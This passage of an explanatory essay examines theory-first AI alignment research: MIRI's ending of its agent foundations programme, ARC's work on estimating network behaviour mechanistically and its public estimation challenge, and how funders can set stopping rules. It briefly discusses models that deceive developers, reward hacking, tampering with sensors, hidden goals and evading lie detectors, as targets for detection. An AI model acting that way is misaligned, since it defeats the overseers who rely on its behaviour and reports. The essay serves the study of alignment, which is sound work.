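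If the team carried out good ideas badly, someone else might succeed with them, but if the ideas were wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt. Outsiders could not tell which was true because they had not seen the work.

### The decisions of 2023 and 2024

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. According to MIRI (2024), its turn towards governance and raising public awareness began in 2023. It announced the new strategy in 2024, which was mainly to persuade governments to stop the development of AI more capable than people. In December 2024 MIRI explained that alignment research, its own and the rest of the field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

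The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's managers considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways. They praised the team for some "stellar work" and a true attempt at one of the most important problems.

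This announcement contains no claim that the ideas were wrong. Lack of time can be a sufficient reason to stop, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an approach can work at all, and that if it can, the team has a 1 in 30 chance of success each year. With 40 years available, its overall chance of success is

0.3 × (1 − (29/30)⁴⁰) ≈ 22%

With only five years, it is

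0.3 × (1 − (29/30)⁵) ≈ 5%

The team's prospects have fallen by more than three quarters, although nobody has learned anything new about its ideas. MIRI's leaders also saw a better use for their time, because policymakers and the public were more receptive to warnings about AI in 2023 than the leaders had expected.

### What evidence the leaders had

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute based its decision to move away from agent foundations on how quickly AI was advancing and how slowly the research was going. No experiment or proof had counted against the agenda. Anyone could check the speed of AI progress by using the latest models. Judging the pace of the research required an estimate of how much work was left, which the announcement of the team's departure does not give.

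MIRI once collected evidence that might have helped. At the start of each year, a senior researcher predicted how much progress it would make in each research area. Garrabrant took over this job from Soares in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), which divided the work into five areas. If MIRI had continued until 2024 and published the scores, outsiders could have seen whether the team regularly fell short and by how much. The record would have measured only whether progress matched the team's expectations, but sponsors have good reason to revise their estimates when a team always takes three times as long as it predicts.

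The 2017 programme shows why forecasts of this kind are useful. Its leaders were confident in 2018, disappointed in 2019 and had largely given up by the end of 2020. They changed their minds about their own ideas, which counts against the suspicion that they were simply attached to past work. But within three years their judgement was badly wrong at least once, either when they started or when they stopped. Agent foundations depended on the judgement of the same two people. Their pessimism in 2024 deserves only somewhat more trust than their optimism in 2018, mainly because by then they had watched the research for a decade.

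### Praise, regret and older criticism

Many readers of MIRI's new strategy welcomed it as realistic and humble. One objected that MIRI would probably gain little political influence while discouraging others from doing technical research.

Comments on MIRI's announcement about its agent foundations team were also divided. Some people saw advantages in the split because the researchers could now raise money from funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure, but after speaking to the team he decided they would be better off without managers who had lost hope in their work. He began helping them look for a new organisation to support them legally and financially. A MIRI employee explained that the leaders had too little hope in the research to keep supporting it, though he was glad somebody was doing it. One reader asked for a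 post-mortem on the whole programme.

A commenter raised a harder question, surprised that MIRI would campaign for a pause in AI development but stop funding research that could use the extra time. In the example above, a pause long enough to restore the 40 years would also restore the team's 22% chance. MIRI's leaders expect catastrophe without a pause, whatever the team does, so they should judge the research mainly by what it could achieve during a pause. Some supporters of a pause hope to use it to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to more capable people. The commenter pointed out that those people would still benefit from earlier work.

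MIRI could answer that its money would do more good if spent on making a pause more likely, and that researchers could return to the subject afterwards. This is reasonable if they can restart quickly. But when a small group breaks up, its members may take other jobs, and much of what they know about which approaches have failed is not in their papers. MIRI's reason justified moving its leaders and most of its money to policy, but not clearly refusing to host a team that raised its own funds. Hosting researchers whose work the leaders did not believe in would have had drawbacks too.

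Critics had argued years earlier that the research was unlikely to help however much time it had. Rice and Manheim report that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for anyone to build further theories or systems on them. Paul Christiano suspected that good reasoning is inherently messy, in which case no elegant theory of it exists. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2017 that existing mathematical theories of ideal reasoners had not proved applicable to real AI. Wei Dai thought decision theory was valuable for understanding how AI could fail, but he had given up his own research on it by 2012, partly because he feared that it would speed up AI development.

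If Shah or Christiano was right, MIRI could have ended the programme long before it ran short of time. Soares replied in 2018 with the example of Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism intuitively and filled hundreds of pages with notes before James Clerk Maxwell expressed the same ideas in a few equations. But Faraday was also doing experiments, from which he learned when his intuitions were wrong. The events of 2020 and 2024 did not settle whether an exact theory of agency exists. Dewey's doubt about the practical use of such a theory is now better supported, because developers have built highly capable AI without one.

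### A new home in 2026

Demski wanted to keep working on the same subject. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's closure. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, as one would expect if his skills were much more valuable in that work than elsewhere.

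Demski's main research question was when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its desirable properties, such as those that make it safe. This depends on when one intelligence can justifiably trust another, so people might also learn from the answer when to trust an AI. He also wanted to publish more. He thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed its research by depriving it of outside feedback, and he had never understood how secret results were supposed to affect the world.

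At first the former team had no leader or common agenda, and its members planned to work as independent researchers. Two years later, some of them joined the same organisation. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch of Sequent, which Irving renamed Resolution two weeks later (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). By September, Resolution had an agent foundations team of Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes the work as continuing in the spirit of MIRI's. The team's projects concern how minds form concepts, when agents can trust one another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen lists logical induction, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism among the results the team wants to build on.

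Gillen largely shares MIRI's concern about time. He thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race towards it generally matters more than technical safety work. He and his colleagues are continuing anyway because they see value in adding to knowledge that alignment will need. Both choices could be sensible, since MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, can reach a large audience, while Gillen's team has unusual mathematical skills.

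The new team also hopes to use AI to work faster, which could weaken the argument that too little time remains. Resolution cites AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry as a sign that models can now help with theory. In the example above, making the team five times faster would raise its chance of success within five years from 5% to about 17%. But Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and agent foundations still lacks many of the definitions it needs. A model that can prove any clearly stated theorem would speed up the work only after somebody had decided which theorems to state. Gillen is unsure how much AI will help.

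### Who abandoned what

MIRI abandoned agent foundations as an institution, but the researchers at the centre of the work did not. The wider field had never really taken it up. Rice and Manheim noted in 2022 that MIRI's own staff did most of the research and that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' work, records that one of the subject's main historical supporters had left it. If Demski and Garrabrant had taken jobs in other subjects, MIRI's decision might have nearly ended the programme. Instead, the team lost much of a year and its shared workplace, and the work later continued under a different employer.

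The 2017 programme came much closer than agent foundations to being abandoned altogether. Some staff tried to rescue it after the 2020 statement, but they had no outside community to turn to because MIRI had kept the technical details private. The definitions, theorems and open problems of agent foundations had been published, so its researchers could take this work to another organisation, where people from outside the original team, such as Gillen, could join them.

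## How did the Alignment Research Center give its theory a test it could fail?

MIRI's theorists worked on problems that no experiment on an existing AI could settle. ARC, which Christiano founded in 2021, started in much the same position. It has always wanted to judge a model's safety by how the model works inside, but it has changed the claim it is trying to establish. Since 2025, it has had a claim that a computer can partly score.

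### From hidden knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC's early work was on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has but may not reveal in its output. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict what its security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict a normal picture even though it has detected the theft. The bank wants to find out about the theft, but it has trained the model only to predict the picture. The physicist who blogs as eregis recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that this work made sense as philosophy but was hard to translate into experiments on existing models. Researchers could look for flaws in a proposed solution by imagining a model that would defeat it, but they could check little else.

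In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues published a paper on heuristic arguments, which mathematicians often use to estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. For example, about one number in 14 near one million is prime. If we assume that whether a number is prime has no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, we would expect about one number in 190 to be the first of two primes that differ by two. The real figure is closer to one in 145, partly because numbers that differ by two are either both odd or both even, and a better heuristic argument takes this into account.

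ARC's researchers came to believe that heuristic arguments fail only where there is more structure to find. Their no-coincidence principle holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. A neural network is a mathematical object, so its surprising behaviour should have an explanation too. They hoped a computer could build this explanation while training the network. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but another program could use it to predict what the network would do.

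The evidence for this was thin. ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a suitable explanation, but they chose the examples and judged the explanations themselves. There was no formal language for writing such explanations down, so they couldn't show that a particular fact had no such explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post, ARC researcher Eric Neyman acknowledges that the group had no particular benchmark for judging its progress or deciding when its methods were good enough.

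ARC could compare methods in one project, which tried to estimate how often a model would produce some very rare output. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that methods using the model's internals beat simple random sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks and a more general claim.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. ARC's matching sampling principle is the claim that, for any type of network, some method that works from the network's structure can do at least as well with the same amount of computation, on average over random networks.

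It is easy to see how calculation can win when the network is a single unit. Let the input *x* be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the unit's output be max(0, *x*). Its average output is

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so the mean of 100 samples has a typical error of √(0.341/100) ≈ 0.058. Reducing that error to 0.001 would take about 341,000 samples, while the formula gives the exact mean immediately.

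ARC cares about this because a dangerous action may be too rare to appear in any sample. Neyman's example is a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples would be enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and someone who understands the system and can tell that the conditions are independent could multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing the catastrophe itself would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimated probability, even if the catastrophe had never occurred in training.

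The principle sets three conditions. The method must take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network *N* times. Its average squared error must be no larger than the variance of the output divided by *N*, which is the error that sampling achieves. The method must also be "mechanistic", which ARC explains informally as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

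This third condition has odd consequences. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, sampling will give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic method will add up only those 100 outputs and estimate 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a reason, and the method needs an explanation of that reason before it may estimate an average of 1.

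The explanation is an extra input, and for a trained network it may be about as long as the network. Because an explanation could simply state the average without explaining it, ARC requires the same explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version of the principle adds that a computer must be able to find the explanation during training, using an amount of computation proportional to the training. If that doubled the cost of building a model, Neyman would consider the extra expense small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

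Anyone can check the first two conditions with a computer or a proof. The third is still a matter of judgement, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The principle that a good method exists is also hard to refute outright, because failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. But an attempt to beat sampling on a particular kind of network can clearly fail.

### Why layers make the calculation hard

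Most of ARC's tests use multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a function such as max(0, *x*). The formula for one unit works because its input follows a bell curve, but later units combine earlier outputs, which don't follow a bell curve and aren't independent of one another.

For example, suppose one unit computes *a* = max(0, *x*), another computes *b* = max(0, −*x*), and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, *a* − *b*). Since *a* − *b* is just *x*, the last unit's average output is 0.399 again. Treating *a* and *b* as independent gives *a* − *b* a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682 instead of 1, which lowers the estimate to 0.329. Tracking the covariance of *a* and *b*, which measures how they vary together, corrects this error.

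But covariance isn't always enough. If the next unit computes max(0, *a* + *b*), its output is the absolute value of *x*, which has a mean of 0.798. Treating *a* + *b* as a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives an estimate of 0.824, which is too high. *a* + *b* is never negative, but the bell curve includes some negative values, and the unit would replace these with 0, raising the mean.

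Cumulants describe such deviations. The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to the output, without running the network on any input.

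The method has to stop at some order, because the number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order and 4 billion fourth-order, although many are duplicates. Leaving out the rest introduces an error, which later layers can make worse.

### What ARC found

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that the method works for random networks that are wide enough. To reach a mean squared error of ε² in a network with *n* units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error and polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover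 max(0, *x*).

Wu and colleagues then tested the algorithm on networks that do use max(0, *x*), comparing its estimates with the average of about 17 billion samples. At a width of 256 and with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions were roughly 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling, though Wu and colleagues expect them to beat it again in wider networks. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, and their unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling.

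The experiments also tested the theory behind the algorithm. The theory correctly predicted how quickly the error would shrink as networks got wider, and that the error would not shrink at all without two particular corrections.

The algorithm did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that budget would usually produce no such event. The researchers also used the algorithm's estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the small network stops being random as it learns.

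Christiano and his colleagues had already described cumulant propagation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the details that made the method accurate to the decision to compete with sampling. This is good evidence that a measurable target helped the research, whether or not the larger plan works.

ARC has made less progress on trained networks. In 2025 it was studying networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final set of weights. It did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work there, because the method drops high-order cumulants, which training can make large. Instead it planned to supply some of the necessary quantities as an explanation, which it believed a computer could learn during training. The remaining step was to sum an infinite series. ARC could do this by brute force if the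 hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were merely large. It had no experimental results, and Neyman said that even a solution would cover only a fairly narrow setting.

### A public contest

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to do better in its White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the competition company AIcrowd. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each unit in the final layer. They could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. In the two prize rounds, the budget was enough for roughly 65,000 runs of the network. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, counting any share below 10% as 10%.

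The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The results depended heavily on the shape of the network.

| Round | Units per layer | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant propagation, with small trained networks to improve its estimates |
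| Phase 1 ($50,000) | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 ($100,000) | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation far ahead of sampling, on interim scores |

ARC made the networks deeper for Phase 1 because it knew that its algorithms handled depth badly and wanted somebody to improve them. But the best entries tended to be based on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that its analytic method lost even to plain sampling. The team then switched to a sampler that chose its inputs more cleverly, and its score improved by a factor of 23.

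For Phase 2, ARC made the networks wider and shallower, and said it did so to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the error grows with the ratio of layers to width, raised to the power of the highest cumulant order used. If so, the change, which cut that ratio by a factor of 8, would cut the error of a third-order method by a factor of 8³ = 512.

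The new networks suited ARC's approach. By September, a one-person team called 504aldo had reported an interim score about 200 times better than sampling's in *Everything we tried*. The entry used third-order cumulants and an approximation of the fourth-order ones. It ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard, and 504aldo did not know how the leaders' methods worked. The language model Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

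A method can score well without improving anyone's understanding of the network. One step that halved 504aldo's error relies on a pattern in the fourth-order cumulants that 504aldo found by fitting data and could not explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer separate prizes for methods that improve understanding, and give less weight to entries that depend on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code.

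Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and a contestant wrote that the winners were due on 15 November. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed no post about the results on its blog that month. Even a clear victory for cumulant propagation would have to be weighed against Phase 1. The principle is supposed to cover every type of network, including narrow and deep ones, and nobody has shown that a mechanistic method can match sampling on those. ARC can correctly reply that it predicted only what the best *possible* algorithms would look like, and that someone may still find one for deep networks, but no contest could contradict a prediction in that form.

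### The obstacles a former researcher saw

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, then published a series of posts on the obstacles to its plan. ARC supported the project and linked to the posts from its blog. Soon after he arrived, Matolcsi volunteered to explain the agenda publicly, but he never felt he understood Christiano's view well enough to do it. If a capable researcher couldn't explain the plan after working on it for more than a year, outsiders have little hope of testing it.

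Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model given "Barack" will predict "Obama" because the names appeared together in its training data, and the full reason lies in American history. Anyone explaining the model must therefore take some regularities as given. But if they may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, they will miss a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers. He did not see how to decide which regularities could be taken as given.

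The search for explanations also has to use its limited computing power on the right things. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. A program searching for the best explanation might then use up its time rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception.

Other difficulties arise when a model relies on things outside itself. If it uses a search engine, a complete account of its success would have to include the contents of the internet. If it hires people to guard a diamond, the natural explanation for why the diamond is safe is that competent people want to keep it safe. The same kind of explanation would fit competent people faking the camera footage.

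Matolcsi thought ARC might discover a useful technique along the way, but he was much more pessimistic about the full plan than his former colleagues, who usually gave it a 10–20% chance of succeeding. In 2025 one of them moved somewhat towards his view, conceding that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with regularities in real data.

Christiano answered in more detail after he returned to ARC in 2026. He now thinks that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world may be taken as given. For example, ARC should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out a number of games. In 2025 ARC might have accepted the queen's value without explanation. For models trained on real data, he wants to assume only the simplest facts about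 the data that account for the model's performance. He could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that the model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which details deserve an explanation. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should capture all the structure the network has learned. The estimating program would treat the remaining details as random and become more accurate with more computing time. Christiano agrees that if an AI builds or hires other agents, ARC's methods can't guarantee that those agents are aligned. He would offer the AI the same techniques ARC offers human researchers.

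These answers make the agenda easier to test because ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess program by saying that the program's behaviour was an unexplainable regularity. Christiano acknowledges that they also make the agenda more ambitious, and they are still plans. He has not yet shown that learned facts can be separated from computation in a real language model, and he prefers to leave that problem until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

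### Christiano's odds and his horizon

In his 2026 post about returning to ARC, Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training. He gives this less than an even chance.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. These goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extending this to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure, he expects the next few years of work to reduce that risk by about 2% in relative terms,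 for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Christiano also wrote that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its bet is now specific and falsifiable. He wrote this in 2026, so the twelve months end in 2027. Most theory-first groups have not gone this far, but this isn't yet a stopping rule, because he did not put a number on "significant" or name the result that would count as failure.

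In a discussion of the contest, an ARC researcher wrote that adequate algorithms for random networks probably exist, but that if they don't, ARC wants to find out soon and give up on the project. This commitment is unusually direct, but it has no deadline and doesn't define "adequate". Judged by the first contest round with prizes, ARC's methods were not adequate for deep networks, although they had already outperformed sampling on wide networks in ARC's own paper.

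### What success on random networks would show

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a claim for a starting case and then that it carries over from each case to the next. Random networks are the starting case, because every network has random weights before training. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, so that the estimates stay accurate.

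That step is largely untested. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer writes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which it must identify structure and use it to improve an estimate. He thinks good toy examples would be a big advance and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag". The leading idea is to describe structure through compression, by treating a trained network as a typical member of a more orderly family of networks. ARC already doubts that this will work in its original form.

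The group plans to watch the whole training process because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what the program does. If a network's weights could be just as unreadable, researchers would have to record its structure as it formed during training.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is even less developed. It aims to notice when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, as when a camera shows a safe diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. Winer thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score it. But nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and he says he can't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set it aside,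 so the part of the agenda closest to its original question about hidden knowledge still has no test. ARC has also spent little time on real-world data or on deciding what behaviour an aligned model should have.

Success on random networks would therefore be only weak evidence for the alignment claim. A random network has no goals to hide, and its activity stays close enough to a bell curve for low-order cumulants to describe it well. Training creates the structure that makes a model useful and potentially dangerous, and that structure also makes the present method unreliable.

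Failure would tell us more. Suppose someone gives the full plan a 10% chance of working. If it can work, they expect ARC to master random networks with a probability of 95%, and if it can't, with a probability of 60%. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that random networks are the easier problem. After success on random networks, the plan's chance rises to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

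After a definite failure, it falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%

ARC still has a good reason to start with random networks. Researchers who try to explain a trained model often find a few clear mechanisms surrounded by parts they can't interpret, and they can't tell whether those parts matter. If their methods already worked on a random network, they could follow it through training and see when their estimates began to fail. Estimates that stayed better than sampling's throughout a small network's training would be much stronger evidence for the plan than another record on random networks.

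## Which signs should lead researchers to abandon, reshape or keep an agenda?

Most theory-first groups lack a score like the one ARC's theorists use to check whether their methods beat sampling, so they and their funders have to judge an agenda by how its claims, results and staff change over the years. Six signs can help, though any of them can mislead.

| Sign | What a reviewer would observe | Decision it favours | How it can mislead |
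|---|---|---|---|
| Central claims get vaguer after setbacks | The new wording allows results that the old wording ruled out | Abandon, unless the group can restate the claim precisely | An honest narrowing of the claim can look like a retreat |
| Changes explain failures but predict nothing | Each revision follows a bad result and fits only that result | Reshape, and abandon if the next revision is no better | A correct repair may take years to yield a prediction |
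| Parts become separately checkable | Somebody tests one step of the argument and could have got a bad answer | Keep | Groups may test their safest assumptions first |
| Outsiders can use the results | People with no tie to the group build on its work and do better than with simpler tools | Keep | A tool can be useful although the theory behind it is wrong |
| Insiders leave and give technical reasons | Several of them independently name the same obstacle | Reshape around the obstacle, or abandon if nobody can answer them | Some people leave because other work suits them better |
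| A rival explains the same facts better | The rival accounts for the agenda's successes and predicts something more | Abandon the claim, though perhaps not the goal | A new rival has had few critics |

Vagueness is the easiest of these to check, because a reviewer needs only the group's documents. She can compare the group's claim from five years ago with its current one and list the results that each rules out. Karimian and colleagues' softened claims about gamma do well on this check because they still rule out many results, while Singer's long list of possible functions for oscillations does badly.

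Lakatos called revisions degenerating if they only explain failures, but finding out whether a revision predicts anything can take years. A reviewer can check sooner whether there is separate evidence for the revision, as physiologists had for Milner's inhibitory neurons.

When a group reports that parts of its agenda can now be tested, a reviewer should ask it to rank its assumptions by how likely each is to be false. If the tests don't cover the assumptions most likely to be false, they provide little evidence about the agenda as a whole. For instance, ARC's results on random networks are real tests, but its riskier assumptions are about trained networks.

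Outsiders can't use results if nobody can tell them what the problem is. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion about what mathematicians should do now that AI can prove theorems, one participant asked whether turning alignment problems into neat mathematical puzzles had ever accomplished anything. Another, who had worked on the subject, doubted that anyone could feasibly direct newcomers to the parts that matter, though he said he might be deluded. If he is right, the agenda depends entirely on the judgement of a few people, and a funder has no way to check their judgement.

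Researchers who leave an agenda seldom explain why in public. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. One reader thanked them because "most people pivot quietly". A detailed account such as Matolcsi's criticism of ARC therefore deserves more weight than its rarity might suggest, and a lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that former staff still believe in the work.

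### How much a lack of results should count

The most common observation about a theory-first agenda is that it has shown no progress yet. How much this matters depends on how soon progress should have appeared.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that an agenda is sound, meaning that its central claims are true and the work can reach its goal. If it is sound, she expects a 30% chance each year of a testable result. If it isn't, she still allows a 5% chance, because a mistaken theory can sometimes produce something testable. After five years without a result, the probability that the agenda is sound is

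(0.2 × 0.7⁵) / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 5%

Now suppose that even a sound agenda would have only a 7% chance of a testable result each year. The same five years give

(0.2 × 0.93⁵) / (0.2 × 0.93⁵ + 0.8 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 18%

In the first case the funder has lost most of her confidence, and in the second she has learned almost nothing. Her confidence in the slower agenda would fall to 5% only after about 73 years without results.

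A lack of results is informative only when compared with a forecast made beforehand. A group that has produced nothing for five years can always say it never expected results so soon. That may be true, but nobody can tell unless the group wrote down its expectations at the start.

A group might respond by making a very cautious forecast, but it would then have to seek funding on the basis of that forecast. At 7% a year, even a sound agenda has only a 30% chance of producing anything testable within five years, compared with 83% at the faster rate. Early success would also be weaker evidence that the agenda is sound. A testable result in the first year would raise the probability that the faster agenda is sound from 20% to 60%, but would raise the slower one's only to 26%, because an unsound agenda would have been nearly as likely to produce it.

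If a group counts any theorem or small experiment as a testable result, an unsound agenda can produce such results about as often as a sound one. The forecast should therefore specify the kind of result that would be surprising if the agenda's claims were false.

### How to write a stopping rule

Researchers can turn a forecast into a commitment by setting a stopping rule, which is a result or date, stated in advance, that will end or change the work. ARC has only a rough date so far, and choosing a result is usually harder than choosing a date.

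A DeepMind team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of features people can hopefully read. The team measured how accurately the original activity could be reconstructed from the list. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how accurate it had to be before the features were worth using, so no score would have given the team a reason to stop.

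Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more by trying to use the features. They had predicted that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, would cope better with unfamiliar data if it used a few readable features, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at helping researchers remove knowledge from a model. They were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team kept this use in mind but gave autoencoders a lower priority, because they did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

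They now recommend that researchers choose an intermediate task by asking whether success would make them believe they were closer to the real goal. For a stopping rule, researchers should also ask whether failure would make them believe they were further away. If not, failing at the task gives them no reason to stop.

For example, a group that wants to predict a network's behaviour from its structure might write this rule, which is invented:

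> By 1 March 2028, our method will estimate the average output of a small network more accurately than sampling with the same computation, at every stage of training. It will do this for at least three of five networks that an outside reviewer chooses. If it fails, we will stop working on trained networks and publish what we tried. We may extend the date once, by six months, if the reviewer agrees that a specific, fixable fault caused the failure.

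The rule gives a measure, a threshold and a date, so the group can't later decide that a near miss was good enough. The reviewer chooses the networks because the group would be tempted to choose easy ones. Under the rule, a failure would end only one line of work, and the group's members could still try another approach to the same goal.

The group should also state how likely it thinks the agenda is to pass the test. Suppose its funder gives the agenda a 20% chance of being sound, and the two agree that a sound agenda would have a 60% chance of passing and an unsound one a 10% chance. Passing would then raise the funder's estimate from 20% to 60%, and failing would lower it to 10%. If the group and the funder think sound and unsound agendas are about equally likely to pass, they should find another test before the work starts.

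A group can end up optimizing for any measure used to judge its work. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie. It would score very well on a test full of such models but miss a model that lies more carefully. The reviewer should therefore be free to add a case that the group has not seen.

The DeepMind team uses a much faster version for exploratory work. It sets a period in advance, aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and prefers to discuss the result with someone outside the project. Researchers who have found no useful task by the end may extend the period once. But the team also says in the same post that people may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. This second rule is much weaker, because researchers who like a problem nearly always have another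 idea.

### Would such rules end slow successes?

Important discoveries often come from work whose use nobody could have predicted. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. He thought such reasoning steers people away from major discoveries.

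He has a point, and the calculation about missing results shows how large the loss could be. Suppose 20 of 100 agendas are sound, and a funder stops any that has produced no testable result after three years. The yearly chances are the same as before.

| Yearly chance of a result if sound | Sound agendas stopped | Unsound agendas stopped | Share of the remaining agendas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
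| 30% | 7 of 20 | 69 of 80 | 54% |
| 7% | 16 of 20 | 69 of 80 | 26% |

The rule is harsh but useful for the faster agendas. The funder stops a third of the sound ones, but more than half of those that remain are sound, and the people from 69 mistaken agendas can move to other work. The rule is bad for slow agendas, because she stops sound and unsound ones at nearly the same rate. Stopping rules should therefore suit the pace a group has forecast, and a slow agenda needs a rule about its parts. For example, nobody could have asked Hebb to show a cell assembly by 1954, but people could ask whether assemblies would form in a simulation.

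Even a rule about parts might have stopped Hebb's programme in the 1960s, when little was happening. But because he had published his theory, physiologists could return to it when they had better instruments, and nobody had to pay a team to wait. An idea can survive a stopping rule if the group working on it publishes its definitions and failures. This argument is weaker in alignment, where there may be no time to start again.

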